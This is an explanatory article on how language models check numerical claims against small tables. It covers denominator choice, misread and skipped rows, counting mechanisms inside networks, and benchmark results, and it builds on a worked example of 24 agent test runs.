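# Counting and denominator errors when language models check numerical claims against small tables

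## What it takes to check a number against a small table

Checking a numerical claim against a table means working the number out again from the table's rows and comparing the result with the claim. Large language models now do a good deal of this work. They review scientific papers, a use that reached production scale in 2026, according to *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026). Fact-checkers use them to check statistics in public statements, and *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) studies this use. Financial professionals ask them numerical questions about company filings, and *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) presents a separate checker for the answers.

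Suppose a table lists 24 test runs of two AI agents, A and B. Each row, or record, gives one run's number, agent and outcome. The outcome is "passed", "failed" or, if the run produced no result, blank. The totals are as follows.

| Agent | Passed | Failed | No result | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 15 | 7 | 2 | 24 |

A report on the tests contains the sentence "A passed 75% of its runs, 15 points more than B". A checker usually has only the 24 rows and must work out the totals itself.

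### From the claim to a verdict

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) described the basic procedure before language models were used for it. Its program, AggChecker, translates a claim into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, then runs the query and accepts the claim if the result rounds to the claimed value. It found errors in roughly a third of 53 public articles, some of them from major newspapers, which contained 392 claims in total. The 24 runs show why Jo and colleagues describe the translation as the most challenging step.

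The claim about agent A contains two numbers, a rate and a difference between rates. The rate's numerator is the number of records with the property in question, here clearly A's 9 passed runs. The denominator is the number of records in the group being measured, but the wording doesn't specify which group. "Its runs" could mean all 14 of A's runs, which is the literal reading, or only the 12 that produced a result, since a run that crashed halfway arguably tested nothing. Once the group is chosen, the remaining steps are mechanical: select each agent's rows, count, divide, and subtract.

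| | Only runs with a result | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| A's pass rate | 9/12 = 75% | 9/14 = 64.3% |
| B's pass rate | 6/10 = 60% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Difference | 15 points | 4.3 points |
| Verdict on the claim | supported | refuted |

The verdict depends on whether to count A's two runs with blank outcomes, and only a note on how the testers treated unfinished runs could settle it. This choice can be as hard to see in a formal query as in an English sentence. In SQL, counting rows includes the two runs, while counting the outcome column skips them if the database treats the blanks as missing values. Two nearly identical queries then give 64.3% and 75%.

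The choice of denominator also arises in real databases. In *CLARA*, Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026) start from the question of how common mutations of a certain gene are in a type of lung cancer, where the denominator could be every patient in the study or only those whose tumours were tested for mutations. They compared the two denominators in 124 combinations of gene and cancer type, and counted a difference as material if the rates were more than 5 percentage points apart, or more than 10% apart relative to their average. Only 17 of the 124 differences were material, and the median difference was under a tenth of a percentage point. The difference for the claim about agent A would be material by both measures, at 10.7 points, or about 15% of the average of the two rates. The denominator matters a great deal there because 2 of 14 results are missing, but it hardly matters when nearly every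 record has a result.

People who build checkers also have to choose a denominator when they score them. Aarnes and Setty exclude outputs with no readable verdict. On AVeriTeC, a collection of fact-checked claims, their baseline model gave no readable verdict in 37.5% of cases, so its accuracy there describes only the other 62.5%. They report this coverage gap next to the accuracy.

The "15 points" in the claim are percentage points, the unit for the difference between two percentages, so 75% is 15 points above 60%. A relative change divides that difference by the starting value. Eurostat's *Glossary:Percentage change* (2021) gives the formula as (later number ÷ earlier number − 1) × 100, so 75% is 25% higher than 60%. The style guide of Britain's Office for National Statistics, *Percentages and percentage points*, gives the example of 10%, which falls to 9% if it drops by one percentage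 point but to 9.9% if it drops by 1%. If the claim said "15% more than B", A would be 69%, which matches neither reading of the table.

Comparing two rates also requires applying the same counting rule to both. If B had unfinished runs too, and the writer counted them as failures while leaving A's out, the comparison would be biased towards A regardless of how the agents performed. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026), a catalogue of mistakes in data communication, lists this as "denominator mismatch", which means comparing rates with different bases without adjusting for the difference.

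Recomputed values rarely match claimed ones to the last digit, so a checker needs a tolerance, the distance at which a recomputed value still counts as agreeing with the claim. Hall and colleagues set it at half a unit in the last reported place, so "75%" covers anything from 74.5% to 75.5%. Jo and colleagues allow rounding to any number of significant digits. They would accept "80%" for a true value of 75%, because 75 rounds to 80 at one significant digit, but the half-unit rule would reject it. Both rules reject "75%" for a true value of 64.3%. Differences can need a wider tolerance than single rates. A writer who rounds 66.7% and 44.4% to 67% and 44% before subtracting gets 23 points, but the exact difference is 22.2, so a strict checker will reject the claim.

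The verdict is one of three: supported, refuted, or not decidable from the data. A checker raises a false alarm when it marks a correct claim as wrong, and it makes a miss when it accepts a wrong claim. If the testers had agreed to exclude runs without a result, the claim about A is correct, and a checker that divides by 14 raises a false alarm. If they had agreed to count every run, the claim is wrong, and a checker that divides by 12 makes a miss. If the data don't show any agreement, "not decidable" is the defensible verdict, preferably reported with both rates.

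*A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026) works through a similar real case from a mining company's sustainability report. The claim is that reused or recycled water made up 55.82% of all operational water use across all years. The company's table covers 2017 to 2023 and has one block of rows for all operations and another for mining operations alone. The recycled water row is identical in both blocks and adds up to 1,099,107 megalitres. Total use is 1,968,929 megalitres for all operations and 1,469,271 for mining, so the recycled share is 55.82% with the first denominator and 74.81% with the second.

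The system uses one model to plan the check, another to carry it out and a third to review the result. It chose all the operations and judged the claim supported. The printed calculation contains an error, made by either the model or a typist, that a reader who saw only the verdict would miss. The division line gives the numerator as 1,999,107, which would make the share more than 100%, but the result is still given as 55.82%.

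### How the table reaches a model

A person looking at the table of 24 runs can read down a column, but a language model receives the table as a string. Software writes the table out row by row, with commas, vertical bars or HTML tags between the cells, and splits the text into tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model processes. In comma-separated form, the table might begin "run,agent,outcome", then "1,A,passed", then "2,A,failed". The outcomes are no longer aligned in a column, so the model has to connect each "passed" with the "A" in the same row and with a header that may be far back in the string.

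Notation made little difference to accuracy when Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, compared six notations on 1,089 synthetic tables with five models. Comma-separated tables took 149 tokens on average, Markdown tables (which use vertical bars) 217 and HTML tables 392, yet the share of exactly matching answers was 80.8%, 81.0% and 81.2% respectively. The structure of the table had a larger effect. With Markdown, accuracy fell from about 85% on tables with a simple header row to about 74% on tables with merged cells and several levels of headers. The table of runs is of the simpler kind.

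In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined how models process tables internally. A model processes its input in a series of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention sets how strongly each token influences the others. Across 16 models, attention was spread broadly over the table in the early layers and narrowed to the relevant cells in the middle ones. The team also tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 200 lookup questions. In 52.8% of Llama's wrong answers and 74.4% of Qwen's, the model had failed to focus on the correct cell. Each of those questions required finding only one cell, whereas checking A's pass rate requires the outcomes of 14 runs.

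How the model checks the number depends on how people set it up. It can answer without writing any intermediate steps, so that selecting, counting and dividing all have to happen inside the network. It can write out its steps, listing A's runs, keeping a tally and then dividing. Reasoning models do this by default because their training rewards working through intermediate steps before answering. The model can also write a short SQL or Python program to do the counting and dividing, but it still has to choose which rows to select and which group to use as the denominator.

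Du, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, compared several ways of checking the same claims. On TabFact, a collection of claims about Wikipedia tables, the small model Qwen3-8B reached 58.0% accuracy when it answered immediately. That is not much better than guessing, since supported and refuted claims are about equally common there. Accuracy rose to 77.6% when the model wrote out its steps, 82.0% when it used Python and 83.8% when it used SQL.

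On SciTab, whose claims come from computer science papers, the order changed, with written steps scoring highest at 64.3%, followed by SQL at 61.3% and Python at 57.1%. The researchers also examined 20 errors that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, made with Python on SciTab. They traced 14 to the data, including vague or underspecified claims and wrong reference labels. Code cannot supply the missing denominator when a claim gives a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of.

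Answering at once and writing out steps both require a table small enough for the model to read whole. Theologitis and Suciu (2025), in *Thucy*, observe that most checking systems handle a single table, typically of a few hundred rows, that fits in the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at one time). *ClaimDB* (2026) instead uses databases that average 110 million tokens per claim. No model can read that much at once, so it has to query the data.

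### Four kinds of error

The figure for agent A can be wrong in four ways. Misreading, or a data referencing error, means citing a table value incorrectly or leaving out rows that the task requires. Miscounting means getting the wrong total from the right rows. Miscalculating means dividing or subtracting the right counts incorrectly. A denominator error means dividing by a group other than the one the claim is about, even if every count and division is correct. The examples below assume the claim concerns only runs with a result, so 75% is the right answer.

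| Kind of error | Example | Rate for A |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Taking one of B's failed runs for A's | 9/13 = 69.2% |
| Miscounting | Finding 8 passes among the right 12 rows | 8/12 = 66.7% |
| Miscalculating | Working out 9/12 as 0.72 | 72% |
| Wrong denominator | Dividing A's passes by the runs of both agents | 9/24 = 37.5% |

The steps do not seem equally hard. With Markdown tables, the models that Kim and colleagues tested matched the reference answer on 83.1% of lookups, 92.3% of counts and 95.5% of comparisons, but on only 52.9% of aggregations, which ask for a numerical summary of several cells. The weakness in aggregation is probably smaller than it looks, because exact matching also penalises differences of notation, and comparing only the numbers raises overall accuracy from 81% to about 94%. The score for counting may overstate the models' ability, because Kim and colleagues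 kept only questions on which two small models agreed with the reference answer, and this filter is likely to have removed the harder counts.

The final figure rarely shows which error produced it. A checker that misreads the two blank outcomes as failures gets 9/14, or 64.3%, and so does a checker that reads every cell correctly but divides by all of A's runs. Errors can also cancel out. A checker that skips three of A's passed runs and one failed run gets 6/8, or 75%, and reaches the right verdict using only two thirds of the runs with recorded outcomes.

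Error labels based only on final answers can mislead. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, describes an example from a financial auditing contest, the FinReason Cup 2026. For each case, entrants had to give the figure that a company reported and the figure implied by the accounting relationships in its filing. If the reported figure was right and the implied one wrong, the scorers recorded a calculation error. One of the three rules behind the cases flags amounts that should not be negative. In all 110 published practice cases for that rule, the correct answer was the reported figure with its sign reversed, so the scorers could record a calculation error where there was no sum to calculate.

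Beskorovainyi, who also competed, used the published error rates to work out the minimum number of calculation errors that must have fallen on cases of this kind. For the two entries that shared first place, it was at least 11 of 12 and 12 of 13. The estimate assumes that the unpublished test cases follow the same pattern as the practice cases. If they do, nearly all of the winners' "calculation errors" came from choosing the wrong fact or method, and better arithmetic would have fixed almost none of them.

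## Misread cells and skipped rows

To check the claim about agent A, the model must first read the outcomes of A's runs. A mistake here makes the result wrong even if the model then counts and divides correctly. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of data referencing error. In an incorrect citation, the model might write that run 2 passed when it failed, copy from the neighbouring column, or make up a value. The other kind is omitted information, such as leaving one run out of a list of A's runs.

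A single slip of either kind can change A's pass rate, here again counting only runs with a result.

| Slip | Rate for A | Lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9/12 = 75% | 15 points |
| Skips a passed run | 8/11 = 72.7% | 12.7 points |
| Skips a failed run | 9/11 = 81.8% | 21.8 points |
| Skips a run with no result | 9/12 = 75% | 15 points |
| Reads a passed run as failed | 8/12 = 66.7% | 6.7 points |
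| Reads a failed run as passed | 10/12 = 83.3% | 23.3 points |

With a tolerance of half a percentage point, four of the five slips cause the model to flag a correct claim as wrong, even though its division is right every time. Skipping a run removes it from the denominator, and sometimes from the numerator too, so it changes the rate less than misreading the same run would and is harder to notice.

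### How often models misread tables

Yang and colleagues tested nine models, which they put at 1.7 to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on questions from WikiTableQuestions, a collection based on Wikipedia tables. They also tested Qwen3-8B on questions from TableBench and FinQA (which covers company finances), on the scientific claims in SciTab, and on ToTTo, where the task is to describe a table in writing.

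Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged the responses by checking every cited value against the table and every list against the rows that should be on it. The researchers also gave it the correct answer to each question, because it was easily misled without one. In one case the table gave the Soviet Union 7 gold medals and 3 silver, and a model copied the 7 as the silver count. The judge missed the error when it had only the table, but caught it when also given the correct answer, Sweden with 4. Three annotators reviewed 100 of its judgments and agreed with 92.67% of them on average. The judge's error rate of about 7% matters much more for a model that rarely misreads the table than for one that misreads it in half its responses.

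| Model | Responses with a referencing error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.71% | 78.38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.04% | 77.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.18% | 75.69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.56% | 43.32% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 19.29% | 76.10% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.52% | 57.76% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 37.96% | 59.78% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.04% | 49.47% |
| Llama4-Scout | 46.48% | 55.71% |

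Among the three Qwen3 models, the larger ones misread less. Training on table questions doesn't seem to have the same effect. Table-R1-Zero-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained this way, answers far more questions correctly than the original, but its responses contain slightly more referencing errors. Qwen3-8B's referencing error rate also varied by task, from 10.55% on TableBench to 33.57% on FinQA.

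A prompt telling Qwen3-8B not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything helped only a little. Its error rate on WikiTableQuestions fell from 14.04% to 12.50%, and its accuracy barely changed. The table format also made little difference, with an error rate of 14.04% for JSON, 14.34% for Markdown and 17.54% for comma-separated values.

Reasoning models often recheck their work, but this doesn't reliably catch a misreading. Yang and colleagues describe a case where Qwen3-8B had to count the first places in a table of 20 cycling results. It listed only 19 rows, omitting the 16th, a win that differed from the row above only in the rider's name. The model noted a possible mistake and went through the rows again, then renumbered them from 0 instead of 1, but it counted 16 wins each time. The correct count was 17. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model relying more on its own text than on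 the table after a first error. A's nine passed runs are even more alike than the cycling results, since they differ only in run number.

### Correct verdicts from misread tables

On SciTab, 65.57% of the responses with a referencing error still gave the right true-or-false answer. In one, Qwen3-8B had to check whether a particular method scored highest. It misquoted a competitor's score of 0.714 as 0.704, which made no difference because the method being checked had scored 0.763. Similarly, a checker that skips one of A's passed runs can still correctly accept the claim "A passed a larger share of its runs than B".

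When there are only two possible answers, a model can also easily be right by luck. On TableBench, where a model has to produce the answer itself, only 13.43% of the responses with a referencing error were correct. But the share on FinQA was 56.88%, even though its answers are mostly numbers, so luck can't be the whole explanation. Many of the misread values there presumably didn't affect the result.

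Scoring a checker only by its verdicts misses these errors. Qwen3-8B gave the right verdict on 77.53% of the SciTab claims, but the published rates imply that about one in eight of those correct verdicts came with a misread or missing value in the reasoning. The same kind of error could change the verdict on a claim with an exact figure, such as "75%".

### Using a critic to catch misreadings

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a second model, a critic, could reduce the errors by checking responses against the table. In the first method, the answering model responds to each question eight times and the critic keeps the responses with the fewest referencing errors. On WikiTableQuestions, this raised Llama4-Scout's average accuracy from 57.0% to 69.9% on questions where some but not all of the eight responses contained an error. Choosing the most common answer gave 64.1% when all eight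 responses were counted and 73.1% when only those the critic kept were counted.

The second method works during the response. The critic checks one segment at a time, and if it finds an error, the model rewrites that segment, up to eight times, before going on. This can stop an early misreading from causing later errors. Accuracy on the full datasets rose by 0.43 points (Qwen3-8B on FinQA) to 11.96 points (Distill-Qwen-7B on TableBench). The answering model stayed the same, so it was often able to read the table correctly even when its first attempt was wrong.

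However, the critic in these tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was given the correct answers, which someone checking a report would not have. Yang and colleagues treat the results as an approximate upper bound. They also trained a small critic, with 4 billion parameters, that works without the answers. Its F1 score was 78.2%, up from 69.5% before training. F1 combines the share of flagged segments that contain an error with the share of segments containing an error that the critic flags. Half of the test segments contained an error, so a critic that flagged everything would score 66.7%.

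The small critic raised accuracy by 0.26 to 6.89 points. On WikiTableQuestions, it cut the share of Distill-Qwen-7B's responses that contained a misreading from 46.04% to 30.59%.

### Looking values up and reasoning with them

Models find a value more easily when the question names it than when they must first work out which values they need. In *TabularMath*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the difference using school mathematics problems whose numbers they had moved into tables. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the table version, the question contains no numbers, and the model must find all four in Janet's row, among rows about other people.

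Accuracy fell as the tables grew. GPT-4 solved 94.5% of the original text problems, but 85.5% with tables averaging 41 cells and 75.2% with tables averaging 162. Qwen3-8B solved 93.3%, 73.2% and 47.3%. When Tian and colleagues asked for just one named value, such as the number of eggs laid per day, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 82.2% of the time even with the largest tables. On average, the models they compared scored more than 20 points lower on full problems than on single lookups. Wrong values were the most common cause of error in the answers they examined by hand. One model took the number of Janet's eggs, 94, from someone else's row but got her other values right.

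Part of the gap follows from the number of lookups. If each lookup succeeded 82% of the time independently, all four would succeed only 46% of the time. Checking the claim about A and B requires reading 24 rows, and even a model that read each row correctly 99% of the time would read all 24 correctly only 79% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Tian and colleagues also tested tables with a missing or contradictory value, where the right response was to decline to answer, equivalent to a verdict of "not decidable" in claim checking. GPT-4 declined for 80.2% of the tables with missing values but only 21.1% of the contradictory ones, while DeepSeek v3 declined for 82.8% and 68.0%. In one failure, DeepSeek v3 read an empty cell as zero and continued. A checker could similarly record A's two blank outcomes as failures. Another model identified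 a contradiction between two values but still gave an answer.

The models in this test were warned that the table might be flawed. The warning lowered accuracy on sound tables of medium size, from 78.4% to 64.3% for GPT-4 and from 87.6% to 68.6% for DeepSeek v3.

Telling a model exactly which cells are wrong may not be enough for it to answer correctly. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave three models tables in which people had either marked the errors or repaired them. When the models could use code, they scored 39.0 to 59.1 points higher on the repaired tables than on the marked ones.

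### Table format and row order

The effect of format depends on the model and the table. In Tian and colleagues' tests, formats that repeat the column name beside each value did better than Markdown, which gives the names once at the top. For Qwen3-8B, the advantage of one such format grew from 2 points on the smallest tables to almost 10 on the largest, but for DeepSeek v3 it was practically zero. Repeating the names also makes every row longer. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) reports that JSON with repeated headers helped with lookups but did worse on ordered computations across several rows.

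Merged cells are a more serious problem because, as Kim and colleagues point out, Markdown and comma-separated text cannot represent them. If a spreadsheet showed agent "A" once, in a cell spanning all 14 of that agent's runs, a careless conversion could leave 13 of the runs with no agent listed. Even a careful reading by the model might then fail to recover the right agent for those runs.

The order of the rows doesn't affect whether the claim about A is true, but it can affect which rows a model finds. Zhang and colleagues asked models to find every row with an error that mattered to a question, and moved those rows without changing their contents. GPT-5 Mini found them all in 43.9% of cases when they were together near the top of the table and in 60.6% when they were near the bottom. All three models did better when the rows were near the bottom, and worse when they were spread out. The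 differences between top and bottom were smaller when the models could inspect the table with code.

Finding faulty rows and finding A's runs are different tasks, but both require finding every row that qualifies. The result suggests that an easy way to test a checker is to shuffle the rows and see whether it still finds the same ones. Zhang and colleagues included a similar step in a workflow that inspects several shuffled copies of a table and then gives the model instructions for handling the errors found. Across five models, the workflow raised final-answer accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 points over a single agent that used code.

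### Do the results apply to the models of 2026?

The error rates for small models probably overstate how often a leading model of late 2026 would misread a clean table of 24 rows. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models misread less, and DeepSeek v3 lost less than 3 points between the smallest and largest tables in *TabularMath*. But omissions still happen. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested 20 model configurations, current as of September 2026, on 70 requests about complete spreadsheets and data files. The models could write and run code, and an attempt passed only if it met every requirement. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts, and the median was 19.3%.

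Garre and colleagues examined four failures in detail. When asked for the codes that record housebound patients, GPT 6 Astra gave three of the eight. Muse Spark 1.3 listed six of nine tenancies. Every entry in both lists was correct, so spot-checking them would not have revealed the omissions. In a third case, GPT 6 Astra stated that a workbook didn't identify who handled a certification, although another sheet did. In claim checking, this kind of mistake leads a model to call a claim "not decidable" when the data could settle it.

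These failures can't be used to estimate an error rate for small tables. The median file had about 3,600 filled cells, while the table of 24 runs had at most 72, and the task writers started from work that AI models had already failed at.

Models can also misread a table because it is given as an image. *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs, scans and screenshots collected from the web. When asked for the value at a given position, such as cell G11, Gemini 3 Pro was right 71.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 65.3%. Those images were often dense or irregular, but the image format itself also seems to matter. In *TeleTables* (2026), a test on telecommunications tables, the older model Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 85.6% with tables as HTML text and 77.2% with tables as images. A checker with only a screenshot of the 24 runs therefore has a harder task than one with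 the underlying file.

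## How models count rows, and why they miscount

Even after reading every row of the test-run table correctly, a checker needs two counts to work out agent A's pass rate, the 9 passed runs and the 12 runs with a result. Each is a count of the rows that meet a condition. Counting all 24 rows is easier because the model doesn't have to decide which rows belong. Checking a claim usually requires the harder kind of count, but many experiments test the easier kind, often with lists of repeated words or letters instead of tables.

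*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) defines counting as the ability to match a number word to the size of a set, which is different from reciting number words in order. A language model can continue "seven, eight, nine" and still be unable to tell that A passed nine runs.

### Counting in a single pass

A model that answers immediately, without writing anything down, has to count while it processes the input. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) examined how models such as Qwen2.5-7B count lists of up to nine items, like "apple, apple, apple". They copied the activations of one item (the numbers the network computes for it) into a blank counting question. The model answered 3 when they copied the third apple and 5 when they copied the fifth. Each item's activations therefore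 seem to include a running count of the list so far. This count was harder to read when the items in a list were different, especially after the first few positions.

Models seem to keep a running count by adding one to its last value rather than recounting the whole list. When the researchers moved the last two items of one list into the first two places of another, the count in the second list tended to continue from the first list's total. The effect was strong when the question came before the list and weak when it came after.

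Commas also encode the count, often more clearly than the items do. Replacing the activations of every comma with those of the first comma cut performance by 75 points on lists of identical items and by 97 points on mixed lists. Line breaks and cell separators might do the same in a table, but these experiments didn't include tables.

Attention complicates counting because it averages over tokens instead of adding them up. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, point out that an attention layer with no information about position would give the same output for a list and for the same list written twice, although every count has doubled. Real models have information about position, so they can get around this. Proportions don't have the problem, since 9 passes in 12 runs and 18 in 24 give the same average. In principle, a model could compute A's pass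 rate more easily than either of the counts behind it.

The same paper proves a limit on counting that depends on the embedding dimension (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token) and the vocabulary size (how many different tokens there are). If the embedding dimension is at least as large as the vocabulary, a very simple network can count perfectly.

Suppose the only tokens are the three outcomes in the table. With three numbers per token, "passed" can be (1, 0, 0), "failed" (0, 1, 0) and a blank (0, 0, 1). Adding up A's 14 runs gives (9, 3, 2), the count of each outcome. With only two numbers per token, the three codes have to overlap. If "passed" is (1, 0), "failed" is (0, 1) and a blank is (0.7, 0.7), the sum is (10.4, 4.4), and the first number no longer equals the number of passes. Yehudai and colleagues prove that once the vocabulary is at least twice the embedding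 dimension, this method always fails on some inputs, with an error that grows at least as fast as the square root of the list's length.

A model can also count by spreading its attention evenly over the matching tokens. If there are nine, each gets a share of 1/9, which the model converts back into a count. But the shares become harder to tell apart as the count rises. 1/9 and 1/10 differ by about 0.011, while 1/99 and 1/100 differ by about 0.0001. To convert them accurately, the network's width must grow in proportion to the length of the list. The practical limit therefore applies to networks of fixed size and bounded weights that answer without written steps.

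Real vocabularies are far larger than embedding dimensions. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and represents each token with 4,096 numbers, according to Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*. However, the proofs show only that difficult inputs exist. A column with two different words and a few blanks is not obviously a difficult input, so the theory doesn't predict errors on the table of 24 runs.

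Yehudai and colleagues also trained small transformers to report how often each token occurred in a sequence, a simple form of counting items that meet a condition. The error rose as the vocabulary grew beyond the embedding dimension, until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Adding layers delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

### Each model miscounts in its own way

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models the same 1,300 prompts, each asking for the total number of items in a list of 3 to 15. The researchers made 20 lists of each length from each of five sources: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, and random strings. The table shows the share of common-word lists that four of the models counted correctly.

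| Items in the list | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | 95% | 75% | 0% |
| 9 | 65% | 85% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 100% | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| 11 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 75% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | 25% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 | 85% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 0% | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen 2.5 32B counted every ten-item list correctly but almost no eleven-item lists, and was much more accurate at twelve. On the longer odd-length lists, it tended to give a neighbouring even number, such as 12 for a list of 11. Llama 3.1 70B undercounted, and 99% of its wrong answers on common words were too low. OLMo 2 32B's wrong answers clustered on a few numbers in the middle of the range, especially 11, 8 and 9. Models in the same family can make different errors. Gemma 2 27B tended to give even numbers, as Qwen 2.5 32B did, but Gemma 2 9B didn't.

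The two counts for A's pass rate are 9 and 12. Qwen 2.5 32B counted 65% of nine-item lists and 75% of twelve-item lists correctly. If errors in the two counts were independent, the model would get both right only about half the time, even with the relevant rows already picked out.

All seven models come from generations that are old by the standards of late 2026 (Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1), so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current leading models. Their errors still help explain why counting fails.

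### Does the count form inside the model?

Miscounting has three main explanations. The model may never form a count, it may lack the capacity to represent a large one, or it may form a count but fail to use it in its answer.

Splitting items into more tokens doesn't necessarily make them harder to count. Ait Hou and colleagues found that all seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 points, even though the random strings took about four times as many tokens per item. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped, so the result doesn't rule out every effect of tokenization.

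The researchers also looked for the count with a linear probe, a simple regression that estimates a quantity from a model's activations. When a model answered wrongly, the probe recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled counts were right about 7% of the time. The network therefore usually contained the correct number, at least for these short lists.

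The idea that a model can run out of layers as it counts comes from Hasani and colleagues. In their experiments, the numbers from 1 to 9 became readable one after another between roughly the 5th and 16th layers, with larger numbers appearing later. This would limit how high a model with a fixed number of layers could count. Such a limit fits the general decline in accuracy on long lists, but it can't explain why Qwen 2.5 32B fails at 11 and succeeds at 14, since a model that had reached its limit at 11 should also fail at 14.

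Two other studies support the idea that the count forms but doesn't reach the answer. In one, Garcia asked models how many cats a passage mentioned when it also mentioned similar animals, so the models had to count only the cats. In Qwen3-8B, a probe could read the number of cats from the model's activations almost perfectly, but the model chose the right digit only 13.7% of the time, even when it could choose only among digits. The direction in which the network stored the count was almost perpendicular to the directions its output stage uses for digits.

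Retraining only the output weights for the nine digits raised that accuracy to 60.7%, but the retrained model got no answers right when it could write freely. Retraining part of the attention mechanism instead gave 83.1% accuracy in free writing, which suggests that the problem starts before the output stage.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models lists such as "apple" repeated ten times with spaces between. Three gave wrong answers, although a probe could read the count in all five. In those three, a feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) wrote the wrong number about 85% to 93% of the way through the network. Replacing the spaces with commas corrected two of the three, so at least those two could count to ten.

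These results don't prove that the models compute the correct count and then fail to output it. Garcia's probe read the activations at the words for cats, so the researcher had already selected the items to count. In Venkatesh's smallest model, the leading number before the faulty block was 12, not the correct 10, and the block changed it to 8, so disabling the block might not have produced the right answer.

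Ait Hou and colleagues' probe also has a limited range. A version trained on lists of up to 10 items gave about 10 for every longer list. The model also does not necessarily use a number that a probe can read. Reversing and halving the output of one late block corrected about 20% of Qwen 2.5 32B's errors on the longer odd-length lists, but only 5.5% of Gemma 2 27B's. In one test on Qwen, the intervention corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

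### How far models can count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested 205 models, including several 2026 releases, on much longer lists. They showed each model a sequence of identical letters, such as "a, a, a", and asked for the exact number of letters, without letting it use tools. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact answer more often than not.

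The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96, Claude Opus 5 reached 179, Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352. Between the release years that Dai and Fan compared, median capacity grew 1.6-fold, while the median context window, the amount of text a model can take in, grew about 80-fold.

A table of 24 rows is well within the median capacity, so most of these models could probably count 24 identical items. A model can still miscount a list within its capacity. The first wrong answer was usually an isolated slip, and the model still counted some longer lists correctly. Beyond its capacity, a model typically went from mostly right to mostly wrong over a short range of lengths. Many of its answers were then round numbers or missed the true count by a round amount, such as 100.

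The separator can greatly affect how many items a model can count, and, as with misreadings, the best format depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted 370 letters separated by commas but only 97 separated by vertical bars, as in Markdown tables. Vertical bars raised GPT-OSS-120B's capacity from 48 to 122. These differences are much larger than the 20% to 30% sometimes seen between repeated tests of the same model.

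Dai and Fan also looked inside six open-weight models. Up to each model's capacity, a probe could read the count well, especially in the early layers. Beyond that capacity, the probe's reading from the early layers still rose with the true count, but more slowly, and its reading from the last layer fell. No part of the network they examined still gave the exact count.

This helps reconcile the rival explanations. On short lists, the model often forms the count internally but still gives the wrong number. On long lists, the internal count becomes less precise, as a limited counter would predict, and the later layers also fail to pass on the information that remains. For a table of 24 rows, the failure to express the count probably matters more, although a weak model's internal count could already be imprecise at that length.

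### Counting in written steps

Writing the items down lets a model keep its count in the text. When Ait Hou and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B to list the items before giving the total, accuracy rose to 98–100% on lists of 10 to 15 items. OLMo 2 32B, which had failed on almost all such lists, also reached 97% or more. The models could therefore count these lists, but not reliably in a single pass.

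Extra reasoning time didn't have the same effect in Dai and Fan's tests, which compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the typical model produced 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen models had run out of tokens before finishing, but giving them four times as many raised the overall median change only from zero to one item.

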